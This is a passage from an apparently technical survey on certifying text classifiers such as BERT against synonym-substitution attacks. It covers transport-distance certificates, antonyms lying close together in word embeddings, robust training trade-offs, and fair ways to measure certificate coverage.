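Yang and colleagues point out that most points in embedding space correspond to no word, so a model can fail certification over the continuous space and still be safe against every real substitution. They avoid this problem by classifying every text in the region. For a fixed number of swaps r, the number of texts grows roughly as the r-th power of the original text's length, so this is practical for short texts and small r.

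The test allowed up to five synonyms per word and used an ordinary BERT classifier, with no special training or random noise. MR is a set of film reviews averaging 20 words each. The times are averages over the certified texts.

| Listed swaps allowed | MR certified | Time per text | IMDB certified | Time per text |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 80.0% | 0.2 seconds | 87.3% | 3 seconds |
| 2 | 60.0% | 2.5 seconds | 74.1% | 4 minutes |
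| 3 | 43.5% | 21 seconds | 61.5% | 1 hour 47 minutes |
| 4 | 32.5% | 46 seconds | not reported | not reported |

With the distances in the 20-word example, the region for four listed swaps is identical to the transport region at a limit of 2.2. Enumeration could certify a transport region by listing every text within the limit and classifying each one. For the example, this would take up to 3.2 million runs of the classifier. BERT could not process that many texts in 46 seconds, so the reviews that Yang and colleagues certified at four swaps were probably short or had few replaceable words. Enumeration also depends on the distances to unrelated words being much larger than those to synonyms. If unrelated words were at a distance of 0.75, the region would contain about 43 trillion texts, because the limit would allow swaps to any two unrelated words plus a synonym swap.

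Most texts in an uncertified region may still keep their label, although an attacker needs only one that doesn't. Yang and colleagues found a successful attack on 89.9% of the IMDB reviews they tested with BERT. They then drew 5,000 random variants of each review, with up to a quarter of the words changed. For 90.66% of the reviews, more than nine in ten variants kept the correct label.

### What a fair test would report

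A fair comparison would use the same network, original texts and altered versions for every method, and report the share of altered versions that each method covers with a certificate for the correct label. Checking coverage would mean counting the changed words, looking up the substitutes in the synonym lists and calculating the optimal-transport distance, then comparing each result with the limit certified for that text.

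If an altered text changes a classifier's label, no valid certificate for that classifier can cover it. Every sound method would therefore score zero if the altered texts were all successful attacks on the certified classifiers. One solution is to attack an undefended copy of the network and use the resulting texts for every method.

The choice of attack also affects how certificates compare. Sun and Ruan (2023) found in *TextVerifier* that TextFooler changed 15.55 words on average when it fooled BERT on IMDB, while their own search changed 4.50. An attack that minimises the number of changed words favours certificates that count words, and one that minimises total movement favours transport certificates, so a fair test would include both.

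A table comparing the methods needs separate columns for running time and accuracy on unaltered texts. Smoothing and training on interval bounds each produce a classifier that differs from the original network and is sometimes less accurate. The computation required ranges from a single pass through the network for interval bounds to millions of passes for enumeration.

Nobody appears to have published such a test, even without a transport certificate. Zhang and colleagues come close in one respect, because they compare Text-RS, RanMASK and interval bounds on the same networks, test sets and attacks. With a convolutional network on IMDB, they report these accuracies:

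| Method | Unaltered reviews | Reviews attacked with PWWS |
|---|---|---|
| Interval bounds | 83.2% | 77.4% |
| RanMASK | 85.6% | 75.4% |
| Text-RS | 86.7% | 81.8% |

These figures measure how often a particular attack failed, not how many altered texts each certificate covers. The paper gives one average training time for all models, but no certification time for each method. It leaves out interval bounds for BERT.

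Sun and Ruan could not find a comparable verification method to test theirs against. Their method finds the smallest number of synonym swaps that changes a label, while most earlier verification work measured movement in embedding space. However, Yang and colleagues had certified nearly the same kind of region a year earlier. Sun and Ruan instead compared their upper bounds with the results of attacks, which does not show how their certificates compare with others.

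The best example of how to measure coverage comes from work on whole sentences. In *NLP Verification*, Casadio, Dinkar and colleagues (2024) study tasks such as recognising when a user asks a chatbot if it is a robot. They prove that a network gives the same label to every point in a region around a sentence's vector, then generate rewordings of the sentence to measure how well the region covers real language. Small ball-shaped regions were easier to verify but covered fewer rewordings.

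Casadio and colleagues got better results on both measures by building boxes around a sentence and its rewordings. After comparing the volumes of the boxes and balls, they concluded that the improvement came partly from better size and partly from better shape. A similar test of transport certificates could use distance limits that give each region the same number of texts. Any remaining difference in coverage would then come from which texts fall within the limits.

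## Cheap substitutions that change the meaning

A certified region should exclude texts whose correct label is different. A transport ball around a review often includes such texts, because standard embeddings can place a word closer to its opposite than to a good synonym. Allowing words to be reordered freely causes a similar problem, but even when word order is fixed, replacing one word with a nearby one in the embedding space can reverse a text's meaning.

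### Why opposites lie close together

Algorithms that learn embeddings from text rely on the distributional hypothesis, the assumption that words with similar meanings appear in similar contexts. Words with opposite meanings do too. A hotel can be "expensive" or "inexpensive" in otherwise identical sentences, so the surrounding words give the algorithm little reason to separate the two. Mrkšić, Ó Séaghdha and colleagues (2016), in *Counter-fitting Word Vectors to Linguistic Constraints*, list the nearest neighbours of three words in GloVe:

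| Word | Nearest neighbours |
|---|---|
| east | west, north, south, southeast, northeast |
| expensive | pricey, cheaper, costly, overpriced, inexpensive |
| British | American, Australian, Britain, European, England |

In word2vec, another widely used embedding, "good" and "bad" have a cosine similarity of about 0.71, and "bad" is closer to "good" than "excellent" is. If every vector has length 1, two words with cosine similarity c are √(2 − 2c) apart. "Good" and "bad" are then 0.76 apart, compared with 1.41 for two words whose vectors are at right angles.

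Mrkšić and colleagues also compared embeddings with human judgments on SimLex-999, a set of 999 word pairs that people ranked by similarity of meaning. GloVe's ranking had a correlation of 0.41 with the human one, while individual annotators averaged 0.78. An embedding trained on paraphrases reached 0.69, but still put "sunset" and "sunrise", "north" and "south", and "bride" and "groom" among the 200 most similar pairs. People had ranked each of these pairs at least 500 places lower. Mrkšić and colleagues developed a way to push antonyms apart, but GloVe and word2vec do not include it.

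### Six kinds of substitution

Low-cost substitutions other than antonyms can also change the correct label. The table gives the total substitution cost for each example. The first cost is the word2vec distance, and the others are invented for illustration on the same scale.

| Kind | Original | Altered | Cost | Correct label |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Antonym | The food was good | The food was bad | 0.76 | positive → negative |
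| Frequency or quantity | The app always works | The app never works | 0.6 | positive → negative |
| Number | Take two tablets daily | Take twenty tablets daily | 0.6 | safe dose → overdose |
| Name | Allergic to penicillin | Allergic to ibuprofen | 0.7 | penicillin allergy → other allergy |
| Degree | The room was good | The room was tolerable | 0.9 | positive → negative |
| Wrong sense | A cool thriller | A chilly thriller | 0.7 | positive → negative |

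A model that otherwise performs well can misclassify text when an antonym replaces a word. *Balanced Adversarial Training* (Chen, Ji and Evans, 2022) gives an example in which BERT classified "What's the difference between analog and digital system?" and a similar question as duplicates, with 92.2% confidence. When "sameness" replaced "difference" in one of the questions, BERT still classified them as duplicates, and its confidence rose to 97.6%.

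"Always" and "never", or "some" and "no", fit the same places in a sentence, so they share most of their contexts. Attacks may rarely try such swaps. TextFooler, for example, leaves function words unchanged, which probably rules out replacing "some" with "no". A transport certificate makes no exception for function words, so it covers changing "The service is now reliable" to "The service is not reliable" whenever "now" and "not" are close enough in the embedding.

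Numbers, dates and units can often replace one another in the same context, since almost any price or year can appear in the same sentence. The distance between two number words need not grow with the numerical difference. Changing "mg" to "g" multiplies a dose by a thousand. Of the nine examples from Gong and colleagues, the edit from "4/10" to "7/10" in a film review had the smallest distance. *Elephant in the Room* (Xu, Zhong and colleagues, 2020) points out that attacking a reading-comprehension system would be trivial if attacks could change the correct answer, because an attacker could swap one number for another when the question asks for the year of an event.

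Names can also be close neighbours even when they refer to different things. "American" is the first neighbour that Mrkšić and colleagues list for "British". Drugs that treat similar conditions are likely to appear in similar sentences, so their names may be neighbours too, but a classifier that sorts medical notes by allergy has to distinguish them.

Whether swapping one degree word for another changes the correct label depends on where the task divides the scale. Changing "very good" to "fairly good" leaves a review positive if there are two labels, but may lower its rating by a star if there are five. Xu and colleagues give "good" and "tolerable" as a pair that can reverse the sentiment of a sentence.

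A word with several senses usually has only one vector, so words related to any of its senses can lie close to it. Chen and colleagues note that "race" and "competition" are not interchangeable in "the whole race of human kind". *Reevaluating Adversarial Examples in Natural Language* (Morris, Lifland and colleagues, 2020) gives examples of similar mistakes by TextFooler, which changed "surprisingly romantic ride" to "surprisingly sappy motorbike" and "great character interaction" to "gargantuan character interaction". The transport distance between two fixed word vectors is the same in every sentence, so it cannot depend on which sense the writer meant.

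Whether a substitution is harmful also depends on the task, so no single distance can give the right boundary for every task. Changing "good" to "bad" in a news story about a football match leaves its topic unchanged, so a topic classifier should be robust to the change, but a sentiment classifier should not. Conversely, Morris and colleagues imagine a classifier that separates modern from Early Modern English, for which replacing "why" with "wherefore" keeps the meaning but changes the correct label.

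### A limit on the useful radius

Let t be the lowest cost of any substitution that changes a text's correct label. If a classifier labels the original text correctly and has a certificate for every total cost up to some limit above t, the certificate proves that the classifier gives the altered text the same label, which is now wrong. For "The food was good", t is at most 0.76, so a classifier that labels it correctly with a certified limit of 0.8 must also label "The food was bad" positive.

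The limit is tighter for certificates that divide the margin by a Lipschitz constant L. If the classifier correctly assigns opposite labels to two texts, with margins m and m′, its score difference changes by m + m′ between them. This change cannot exceed L times the transport distance between the texts, so the two certified radii add up to at most that distance. For "The food was good" and "The food was bad", the radii can add up to at most 0.76 in total transport cost. If they are equal, each is at most 0.38, which is too small to cover the illustrative swap from "clever" to "smart" at 0.4.

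A longer review may need several antonym swaps before its correct label changes, but each synonym swap also adds to the distance. Suppose a review has ten opinion words and stays positive until an attacker reverses six of them. If each antonym swap adds 0.76, the six add 4.56. A perfect classifier could be certified for distances up to just below 4.56, but that would cover only five synonym swaps if synonyms are as far away as antonyms.

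The same argument limits certified accuracy. A classifier that is always right cannot be certified at a limit of r on any text where t is r or less. If 70% of test reviews had a label-changing substitution at a distance of less than 0.8, the certified accuracy of such a classifier at 0.8 would be at most 30%. If a paper reported 50%, at least 20% of the reviews would have a text within 0.8 that the classifier provably gets wrong.

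In the extreme case, a classifier that labels every text "positive" has a certified accuracy of 50% at every radius on a balanced test set. Certified accuracy alone cannot reveal this failure at large radii, so it is also necessary to check how the classifier labels texts whose meaning has changed. These limits are derived here from the definitions of a certificate and a Lipschitz constant.

### Robust training and missed differences

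Chen and colleagues distinguish two kinds of mistake. A model is fickle if it changes its label when a substitution leaves the correct label the same, and obstinate if it keeps its label when a substitution changes the correct one. Certificates rule out fickleness, so the researchers asked whether training for certificates makes obstinacy worse. Tramèr and colleagues had already found such a trade-off in image classifiers. They attributed it to a mismatch between the distance and the correct labels, where an input with a different correct label is closer to the original than an input with the same one. The same mismatch occurs in word2vec, where "bad" is closer to "good" than "excellent" is.

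Chen and colleagues used the training step from *SAFER*, which randomly replaces words with synonyms from a list. They trained BERT and RoBERTa this way for 15 passes through the data and compared them with normally trained versions. They chose tasks with pairs of sentences because replacing one word with its antonym often changes how the two sentences relate. In MNLI and SNLI, the model decides whether one sentence follows from the other, contradicts it or does neither. In QQP and MRPC, it decides whether two questions or sentences mean the same thing.

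The synonym attack could change any number of words, and succeeded if the model's label changed. The antonym attack could change only one word, and succeeded if the label stayed the same. The table shows how often each attack succeeded.

| Task and model | Synonym attack, ordinary training | Synonym attack, *SAFER* training | Antonym attack, ordinary training | Antonym attack, *SAFER* training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
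| MNLI, BERT | 36.6% | 10.6% | 57.5% | 63.3% |
| MNLI, RoBERTa | 30.9% | 10.0% | 55.9% | 67.2% |
| QQP, BERT | 21.2% | 4.8% | 44.9% | 50.1% |
| QQP, RoBERTa | 18.9% | 4.9% | 40.5% | 46.1% |
| MRPC, BERT | 8.2% | 3.2% | 67.8% | 77.2% |
| SNLI, BERT | 27.5% | 4.2% | 69.9% | 72.1% |

In every row, the model became less fickle and more obstinate. The success rate of antonym attacks, already high for ordinary models, rose by about 2 to 11 percentage points. Accuracy on unaltered examples hardly changed, falling by 0.2 points for BERT on MNLI and 1.6 points for RoBERTa, so a standard test would not reveal the problem. When Chen and colleagues trained with smaller batches, synonym attacks succeeded less often and antonym attacks more often, which also suggests that the two effects are linked.

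The antonym figures probably overstate how often the models were wrong. In one of Chen and colleagues' examples, changing "the weather is great" to "the weather is bad" doesn't affect whether the rest of the sentence implies outdoor activities. A model that keeps its label is correct, but the attack still counts as a success. This overcounting affects both training methods, so it is less likely to explain the increase.

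The synonym lists may have contributed to the increase. Chen and colleagues drew them from GloVe neighbours with a cosine similarity of at least 0.8. Since GloVe puts some antonyms close together, the lists may have contained a few, and training would have directly taught the models to ignore those swaps. The risk would be greater for a classifier trained to be stable throughout a transport ball, because the ball includes every sufficiently close word, whether or not it is a synonym.

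Not all robust training had this effect. Chen and colleagues also tested A2T, which trains on texts altered to fool the model rather than on random synonym swaps. With BERT, antonym attacks succeeded less often after A2T than after ordinary training, slightly so on MNLI (56.5%) and clearly so on QQP (36.3%). With RoBERTa, they succeeded one to two points more often. A2T protected less against synonyms than *SAFER* did, and each of these results seems to come from a single run. When Chen and colleagues added or removed negation instead of using antonyms, *SAFER* training made the models more obstinate on QQP but had no significant effect on MNLI.

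Their own method, Balanced Adversarial Training, also shows that models can become more robust to both kinds of attack. It trains the model to represent a text close to its synonym versions and far from its antonym versions. For BERT on MNLI, the better variant reduced the success of antonym attacks from 57.5% to 34.3% and of synonym attacks from 36.6% to 25.7%. But *SAFER* had reduced the success of synonym attacks to 10.6%, so a model trained to handle antonyms as well loses much of the robustness to synonyms.

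These experiments measure attacks on sentence-pair models, not certified radii of classifiers that read a single text. Chen and colleagues also tested one single-text task, detecting toxic comments. Adding toxic words fooled the available models almost 100% of the time, so they could not measure whether robust training made the models worse.

### Negation and smooth attention

Kassner and Schütze found that a language model filled the blank with "dog" both in "A beagle is a type of ..." and in "A beagle is not a type of ...". Vuckovic and colleagues draw on their theory of attention to suggest that this could come from a "regularity mismatch". Adding "not" is a small change to the words but a large change to the meaning. If attention turns a small change in the input into a small change in the output, the final layer may be unable to tell the two sentences apart.

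Inserting a word, like substituting one, moves a text only a small transport distance. If "not" is on average 1.2 from the other words in a text, adding it to a 200-word review moves the review by 1.2/201, or about 0.006. Adding it to "A beagle is a type of dog" moves the sentence by 1.2/8, or 0.15.

Vuckovic and colleagues proposed this hypothesis but did not test it. Their theorem gives only a very loose upper limit on how much the output can change, so a large change is still possible. The model may have answered "dog" for another reason, such as the strong association between "beagle" and "dog" in its training data.

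The concern is more justified for a classifier trained to have a small Lipschitz constant. If the constant is 1 and two reviews with opposite true labels are 0.006 apart, the classifier can still label both correctly, but its margins on them can add up to at most 0.006. Training that rewards large margins under a fixed Lipschitz constant therefore pushes the classifier towards giving both reviews the same label.

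### What readers make of attacked texts

Attacks on text classifiers usually choose replacement words by embedding distance, so human judgments of attacked texts give some idea of what a transport ball contains. Xu and colleagues collected such judgments for three attacks on Yelp reviews of up to 50 words. For each attack and strength, they sampled 50 altered reviews, half of them originally positive. Paid annotators judged the sentiment of each altered review without seeing the original, and separately judged whether it was a good paraphrase.

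Xu and colleagues concluded that the attacks "cheat" by reversing the sentiment of the reviews. When that happens, the classifier's new label is correct and the attack has not exposed a weakness. TextFooler generally preserved content and sentiment best. It was the only one of these attacks that used an embedding that pushes antonyms apart, but it also filtered replacements by part of speech and sentence similarity, so the embedding may not fully explain the result. It is uncertain how often the attacks reverse sentiment, because the samples were small and the better attacks preserved sentiment more often at higher strength.

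Jin and colleagues found that people mostly gave TextFooler's altered texts their original labels. Morris and colleagues argue that people may call two texts "similar" merely because few words differ, so they asked the stricter question of whether the changes preserved the meaning, on a scale from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree). They required an average of 4 (agree). TextFooler's texts averaged 3.28, and those from GeneticAttack, which breeds altered texts over many rounds, averaged 2.70.

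These ratings do not show that the correct label changed, because a text can lose some of its meaning and keep its label. "Gargantuan character interaction" is strange, but probably still praise. But changing "riveting" to "baffling", as TextFooler did in another review, could well turn praise into criticism.

The attacks also damaged the grammar. An automatic checker found 39% more errors in the altered texts than in the originals, including kinds that people rarely make, such as "can't compares". On short film reviews, human judges could tell original from altered texts 69.2% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. A transport certificate has to cover these ungrammatical texts too, because the distance does not measure grammar. If a reader or a spelling checker would catch them anyway, covering them reduces the certified radius for little benefit.

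Attacked texts have probably changed meaning more often than typical texts at the same distance, because an attack keeps only the texts that change the classifier's label. When a good classifier changes its prediction, one of the most likely reasons is that the correct label has changed. So the better the classifier, the larger the share of "successful" attacks that should involve a real change of meaning.

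### Stricter thresholds and their cost

The obvious fix is to allow only very close replacements. Morris and colleagues used human ratings to set similarity thresholds for a modified version of TextFooler. Their version requires a cosine similarity of at least 0.9 between each word and its replacement and 0.98 between the whole sentences, and it rejects changes that introduce grammatical errors. They give TextFooler's original word threshold as 0.5, which is looser than the 0.7 that Jin and colleagues report.

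| Collection | Meaning rating, original attack | Meaning rating, strict attack | Attack success, original | Attack success, strict |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| IMDB | 3.41 | 4.06 | 85.0% | 13.9% |
| Yelp | 3.05 | 3.94 | 93.2% | 5.3% |
| Short film reviews | 3.37 | 4.18 | 86.6% | 10.6% |

The ratings rose to about 4, and judges found the altered reviews harder to spot, with an accuracy of 58.8%. But attack success against BERT fell by more than 70 percentage points in all three collections. Much of BERT's apparent weakness therefore came from substitutions that the stricter rules exclude. A better search can find a few more successful attacks. GeneticAttack's slower search succeeded on 12.0% of the short film reviews under the same rules.

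Of the three rules, the threshold for words prevented the most attacks. When Morris and colleagues removed it and kept the other two, attack success on the three collections rose to between 53% and 87%. Removing only the sentence threshold raised it to between 23% and 45%, and removing only the grammar check made almost no difference. This is encouraging for methods that measure distances between words, as long as the embedding puts synonyms closer than antonyms. TextFooler's embedding is designed to do that. In word2vec, any threshold that stops "bad" from replacing "good" also stops "excellent" from replacing it.

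A strict threshold leaves out many acceptable rewordings. On the short film reviews, the strict attack averaged 27 queries per review, compared with 77 for the original. Ranking the words takes about one query per word, or roughly 20, so the strict attack apparently had only about seven altered versions to try, while the original tried nearly 60. A certificate for the smaller set is easier to obtain, but it gives no protection when an attacker uses a good synonym with a similarity of 0.85.

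A transport certificate limits only the total distance, so it also cannot enforce a threshold for each word. For vectors of length 1, a cosine similarity of 0.9 corresponds to a distance of 0.45. Covering two swaps at that distance requires a total limit of at least 0.9, which also allows a single swap at 0.9. That distance corresponds to a similarity of only about 0.6, so the limit would cover changing "good" to "bad" in word2vec.

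Limiting how far each word can move, as well as the total movement, would exclude that swap. Enumeration could then skip the excluded texts, and interval bounds could use smaller boxes. But a certificate from a single Lipschitz constant would stay the same size, because its bound on the loss of margin is the same whether one word moves by 0.9 or two words move by 0.45 each.

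## Costly rewordings that keep the meaning, and attempts to repair the distance

Transport balls can also fail in the opposite way, by leaving out rewordings that keep the original meaning. For example, "kidney failure" and "renal failure" are the same condition, but the vectors for "kidney" and "renal" may lie far apart because "kidney" also appears in recipes and everyday conversation, while "renal" appears mostly in medical writing.

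In word2vec, replacing "good" with "bad" in "The food was good" moves the sentence a distance of 0.76. If "grub" were 1.1 from "food", partly because a grub is also an insect larva, a certificate would need a total limit above 1.1 to cover "The grub was good", which is still praise. That certificate would also cover "The food was bad", so no single limit could include the first rewording and exclude the second.

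Replacing a word with a phrase can move a text even farther. If "out of this world" replaces "good", the text grows from four words to seven, and the new words hold 4/7 of the weight. If each of them is 1.2 from the old words, the transport distance is 4/7 × 1.2 = 0.69, compared with 0.76/4 = 0.19 for the swap to "bad". In a 200-word review, the phrase moves the text about six times as far as the antonym does. The distance is symmetric, so replacing the phrase with "good" moves the text just as far. Certificates for one-for-one substitutions do not cover such changes, and this one counts as four edits under edit-distance certificates.

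Whole sentences can change even more. Casadio and colleagues asked Vicuna to rephrase "What are your chances of dying in your sleep?" One answer was "How likely is it that you will pass away while sleeping?", which shares no words with the original.

A repaired distance must place acceptable rewordings closer to the original text than the nearest text with a different meaning. Only the ratio between these two distances matters.

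### Why the size of a radius means little

Multiplying every word vector by ten and dividing the weights of the classifier's first layer by ten doesn't change the score of any text. Every distance between words becomes ten times as large, and the classifier's Lipschitz constant falls to a tenth of what it was, so the certified radius is ten times as large but covers the same texts. The problem also remains, because the substitution distance is now 11 for "grub" and 7.6 for "bad", so "grub" is still farther away.

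Dividing all distances by the average distance between two random words would remove this effect, but it would not help if training moves only some words. Suppose a classifier has a certified radius of 0.9, meaning it is certified against swaps with a total distance below 0.9. If synonyms are 0.4 apart, the radius covers two synonym swaps. After retraining, the radius is 0.7 but synonyms are only 0.1 apart, so the smaller radius covers six.

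### Pushing opposites apart

Counter-fitting, a method by Mrkšić and colleagues, adjusts an existing embedding using dictionaries. It minimises the sum of three terms, which push known antonyms apart, pull known synonyms together, and keep each word at about its original distance from its old neighbours. This takes less than two minutes on a laptop.

Dictionaries supply many word pairs for this. *Specialising Word Vectors for Lexical Entailment* (2017), which uses a related method, draws on 1,023,082 synonym pairs and 380,873 antonym pairs from WordNet and Roget's thesaurus, an average of 11.7 synonyms and 6.5 antonyms per word. But "two" and "twenty" are not antonyms, and neither are "penicillin" and "ibuprofen", so a list of antonyms doesn't make the method separate them.

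Counter-fitting also moves each word pair without regard to other words. *Semantic Specialisation of Distributional Word Vector Spaces using Monolingual and Cross-Lingual Constraints* (2017) identifies this as a weakness. Its method, Attract-Repel, compares each pair with other nearby words, so that synonyms end up closer to each other than to those words.

The proofs still work if the classifier reads the adjusted vectors, because the transport formulas hold for any fixed set of vectors, but the classifier's sensitivity has to be recalculated. If the classifier keeps reading the old vectors and only the distance changes, its Lipschitz constant in the new distance is at most κ times the old one, where κ is the largest ratio of old to new distance between any two words.

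In the example "clever plot and sharp dialogue", the linear classifier had a certified limit of 0.7 on the total cost, and "smart" was 0.4 from "clever". If counter-fitting moves the two words to 0.1 apart, κ is at least 4 and the new limit is at most 0.7/4 = 0.175. A limit of 0.175 covers one such swap, as the old limit did.

This conversion can remove texts with antonyms from the certified region, but it cannot add any text, including the one with "grub". If a text's new distance from the original is below 0.7/κ, its old distance is below 0.7, so the old certificate already covered it. A larger region requires a constant calculated directly in the new distance, or a retrained classifier. This argument follows from the definition of a Lipschitz constant and is not a published theorem.

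### Stretching the space and learning from labels

Xu, Aggarwal and colleagues (2020), in *A Differentially Private Text Perturbation Method Using a Regularized Mahalanobis Metric*, start from the problem that random noise rarely replaces isolated words. Their remedy is to measure a movement v as

√(v<sup>T</sup> (λΣ + (1 − λ)I)<sup>−1</sup> v),

where Σ describes how widely the word vectors spread in each direction, I is the identity matrix and λ, between 0 and 1, sets how much the spread counts. Movement along directions in which words spread widely becomes cheaper, and the noise reaches further in those directions.

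The vote-based certificate still holds after this change. Xu and colleagues prove that replacing words with their mechanism changes the probability of any output by a factor of at most e<sup>ε × total cost</sup>, with the cost measured in the new distance. The certified limit therefore has the same formula in different units. They also bound the conversion between the units. With 300 coordinates and λ = ½, a movement of length 1 measures between 0.08 and 1.41 in the new distance, depending on its direction. Two certificates with the same radius could therefore describe very different regions. The method also uses no information about meaning, so it may bring a rare synonym closer and an antonym even closer.

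Labels can supply that information. The thesis *Supervised Metric Learning with Generalization Guarantees* (2013) explains that learning a distance of this kind from labelled examples amounts to learning a linear projection of the data. The projection stretches directions that help to separate the labels and shrinks the rest.

*Supervised Tree-Wasserstein Distance* (2021) instead arranges words as the leaves of a tree and uses document labels to learn which branches join. The distance between two words is the length of the path between them. For example, "food" and "grub" might share one branch, "good" and "tasty" another, and "bad" might be on a third. If each word is 0.1 from its branching point and the branching points are 1 apart, the distance from "food" to "grub" is 0.2 and the distance from "good" to "bad" is 1.2. A limit of 1 on the total distance now allows the first substitution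 but not the second. The dual form of the transport distance still holds, because path lengths satisfy the triangle inequality.

The tree fixes the example only if the labels put "grub" in the right place. Rare words cause many of these problems, and they appear in too few training documents to provide much evidence about where they belong.

Learned word weights can also cause problems. *Word-Class Embeddings for Multiclass Text Classification* (2019) describes a shift in text classification from weighting rare words most heavily to favoring words that correlate with the labels. Suppose "good" and "bad" have weight 3, "food" and "tasty" have weight 1, and function words have weight 0. In "The food was good", "good" then has three quarters of the total weight, so replacing it with "bad" gives a distance of 0.75 × 0.76 = 0.57.

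Replacing "good" with "tasty", which is 0.5 away, also changes the weight of "food". "Food" and "tasty" now have half the weight each, so a quarter of the weight has to move from "good" to "food". If "good" and "food" are 1.2 apart, the total is 0.25 × 1.2 + 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.55, almost as much as for the antonym. With equal weights, the totals were 0.125 for "tasty" and 0.19 for the antonym. The simple formula for a substitution fails here because it assumes that the new word has the same weight as the old one.

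A distance learned from labels also makes the certificate partly circular. In the extreme case, the distance between two words is the difference between their scores under a linear classifier. The Lipschitz constant is then exactly 1 and the certified radius equals the margin, so the certificate guarantees only that the label stays the same unless the word scores change enough to change it. A less extreme learned distance may still hide a classifier's mistake. If most training reviews that mention a certain director are positive, both the classifier and the distance may treat the director's name as praise. Replacing it with another name would then count as a large change, and the certified region would exclude the substitution that reveals the mistake.

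*Word-Class Embeddings for Multiclass Text Classification* points out that text representations weighted using a task's labels suit only that task. A radius for sentiment classification would therefore give no information about the radius for topic classification.

### Vectors that depend on context

Models such as BERT give a word a different vector in each sentence, so "chilly" could be close to "cool" in "a cool evening" and far from "cool" in "a cool thriller". This could help with substitutions that pick the wrong sense of a word.

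However, changing one word now moves the vectors of all the others. Suppose the swap itself adds 0.4 to the distance in a 200-word review, and each of the other 199 words moves by only 0.02. These small movements add 3.98, for a total of 4.38, about eleven times the distance with fixed vectors. The distance is no longer |a − b|, so it can't be looked up in a table of word distances. It can be computed for a given pair of texts by running BERT on both, but bounding it for all possible substitutions requires a bound on BERT's sensitivity, the same problem that made the Lipschitz certificates fail for deep transformers.

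One could avoid that problem by starting the proof after BERT. The Lipschitz constant of a small classifier on BERT's output vectors may be easy to bound, and dividing the margin by that bound gives a valid radius in contextual distance. But this makes BERT, the part of the system most likely to fail, part of the distance. If a synonym swap moves BERT's output far enough, the altered text falls outside that radius, and the attack can succeed while the certificate remains true.

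### Training synonyms to lie together

Wang, Yang and colleagues (2023), in *Robustness-Aware Word Embedding Improves Certified Robustness to Adversarial Word Substitutions*, change the embedding in order to make interval bound propagation work better. They do this by shrinking the boxes around each word and its synonyms. Their training loss, called EIBC, has two parts:

- It penalises the size of the box, measured by the largest difference between the word and any synonym in each coordinate.
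- It rewards distance from randomly chosen other words, up to a cap α, so that the whole vocabulary does not collapse into one point.

Wang and colleagues prove that, for a fixed network, smaller boxes give a tighter limit on how far the scores can move. The network has to be fixed because of the scale problem. Shrinking every vector tenfold also shrinks every box, but a first layer with weights ten times as large would restore the original bounds. The improvement therefore has to come from bringing synonyms closer together relative to other words.

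The table shows certified accuracy for a convolutional network. The synonym lists are the same for all three versions and come from counter-fitted GloVe vectors.

| Training | IMDB | Yelp | SST-2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Interval training, without EIBC | 76.73% | 88.72% | 69.15% |
| EIBC vectors, then ordinary training | 72.37% | 89.51% | 66.86% |
| EIBC vectors with interval training | 84.78% | 93.66% | 76.95% |

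The combination adds about eight percentage points on IMDB and SST-2 and five on Yelp, with half as many passes through the data. More surprisingly, the new vectors alone (middle row) give almost as much certified accuracy as interval training, and slightly more on Yelp, after a single pass of ordinary training. Further ordinary training lowers certified accuracy because nothing keeps the bounds narrow.

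These gains are easy to interpret because the certified region is defined by a list of words, so moving the vectors does not change which texts it contains. A transport radius in the EIBC embedding would be harder to interpret because it would not be directly comparable with a radius in GloVe. Text-RS has the same problem, since its training also pulls synonyms together.

The cap α controls how far apart other words are kept. When α is low, all words lie close together and the network can no longer distinguish them, so ordinary accuracy drops, though certified accuracy comes close to it. When α is high, the boxes grow again and certified accuracy falls. The results also depend on the choice of distance. On IMDB, adding up the coordinate differences gave 84.78%, straight-line distance gave 81.47%, and counting only the largest coordinate difference gave 60.60%.

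Wang and colleagues also trained with only some of each word's synonyms and then certified against the full lists. As the share of known synonyms shrank, certified accuracy fell rapidly for plain interval training but stayed fairly stable for EIBC vectors with ordinary training, probably because synonyms come in clusters. Pulling "clever" towards "smart", and "smart" towards "bright", also brings "clever" closer to "bright". This is encouraging for a transport certificate, which has no list and depends on unlisted synonyms being close. But the unseen words still came from the same counter-fitted neighbourhoods, so the test provides little evidence about slang or technical terms. The method also does not yet extend to BERT, because interval bounds for attention are too loose.

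### Counting what a certificate covers

Since the radius depends on the embedding, a transport certificate should come with a count of the real substitutions it covers. For each text, this could include how many dictionary synonyms fit within the limit, how many of them an attacker can use at once, and how many rewordings approved by people it covers. The count should also include antonyms, changed numbers and changed names. For "The food was good", it would show that a limit of 0.8 covers one antonym but not "grub", which is far more useful to a user than the limit alone. Using the same altered texts for every classifier keeps the counts comparable even when training has moved the vectors.

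### The embedding gap

Casadio and colleagues have made counts of this kind for regions around whole sentences. They use the term "embedding gap" for the mismatch between a region of vectors and the sentences it is supposed to represent. Some points in such a region may correspond to sentences of the wrong class.

Their tasks included recognising medical queries and questions about whether a chatbot is a robot. The table gives the results of their comparison between cubes around single sentences and boxes built around a sentence and several automatic rewordings of it. It shows how many of these regions the program ERAN could verify, and how many of a larger set of rewordings fell inside any of the regions.

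| Region | Robot questions: regions verified | Robot questions: rewordings inside | Medical queries: regions verified | Medical queries: rewordings inside |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small cubes | 88.67% | 1.95% | 97.86% | 0.09% |
| Cubes ten times as wide | 0.00% | 38.47% | 5.00% | 28.49% |
| Boxes built from rewordings | 1.80% | 47.67% | 50.09% | 28.74% |

The small cubes contain very few rewordings, though their verification results look excellent. For the medical queries, 989 cubes held only 10 of 11,209 rewordings. The boxes for medical queries were about 200 times as large by volume as the wider cubes, yet ten times as many passed verification. Marabou, a more exact program, verified more regions of every kind, including 61.57% of the medical boxes and 37.96% of the wider cubes.

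The boxes had some advantage in this test because the rewordings inside them and those used for counting came partly from the same kinds of automatic change. Many of these changes were typing errors, repeated words or altered word order, not synonyms. The counts in the table also include regions that failed verification.

In a later experiment, Casadio and colleagues counted only verified regions and added rewordings generated by Vicuna. They also trained the network to be stable inside the boxes and discarded rewordings whose vectors were too far from the original. The best network had verified regions around 73.47% of the medical queries, and these held 70.6% of the rewordings. None of the 12,709 rewordings of non-medical sentences fell inside. For the robot questions, 21.89% of the regions were verified, and these held 21.65% of the rewordings. Three regions contained a total of 101 unwanted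 sentences.

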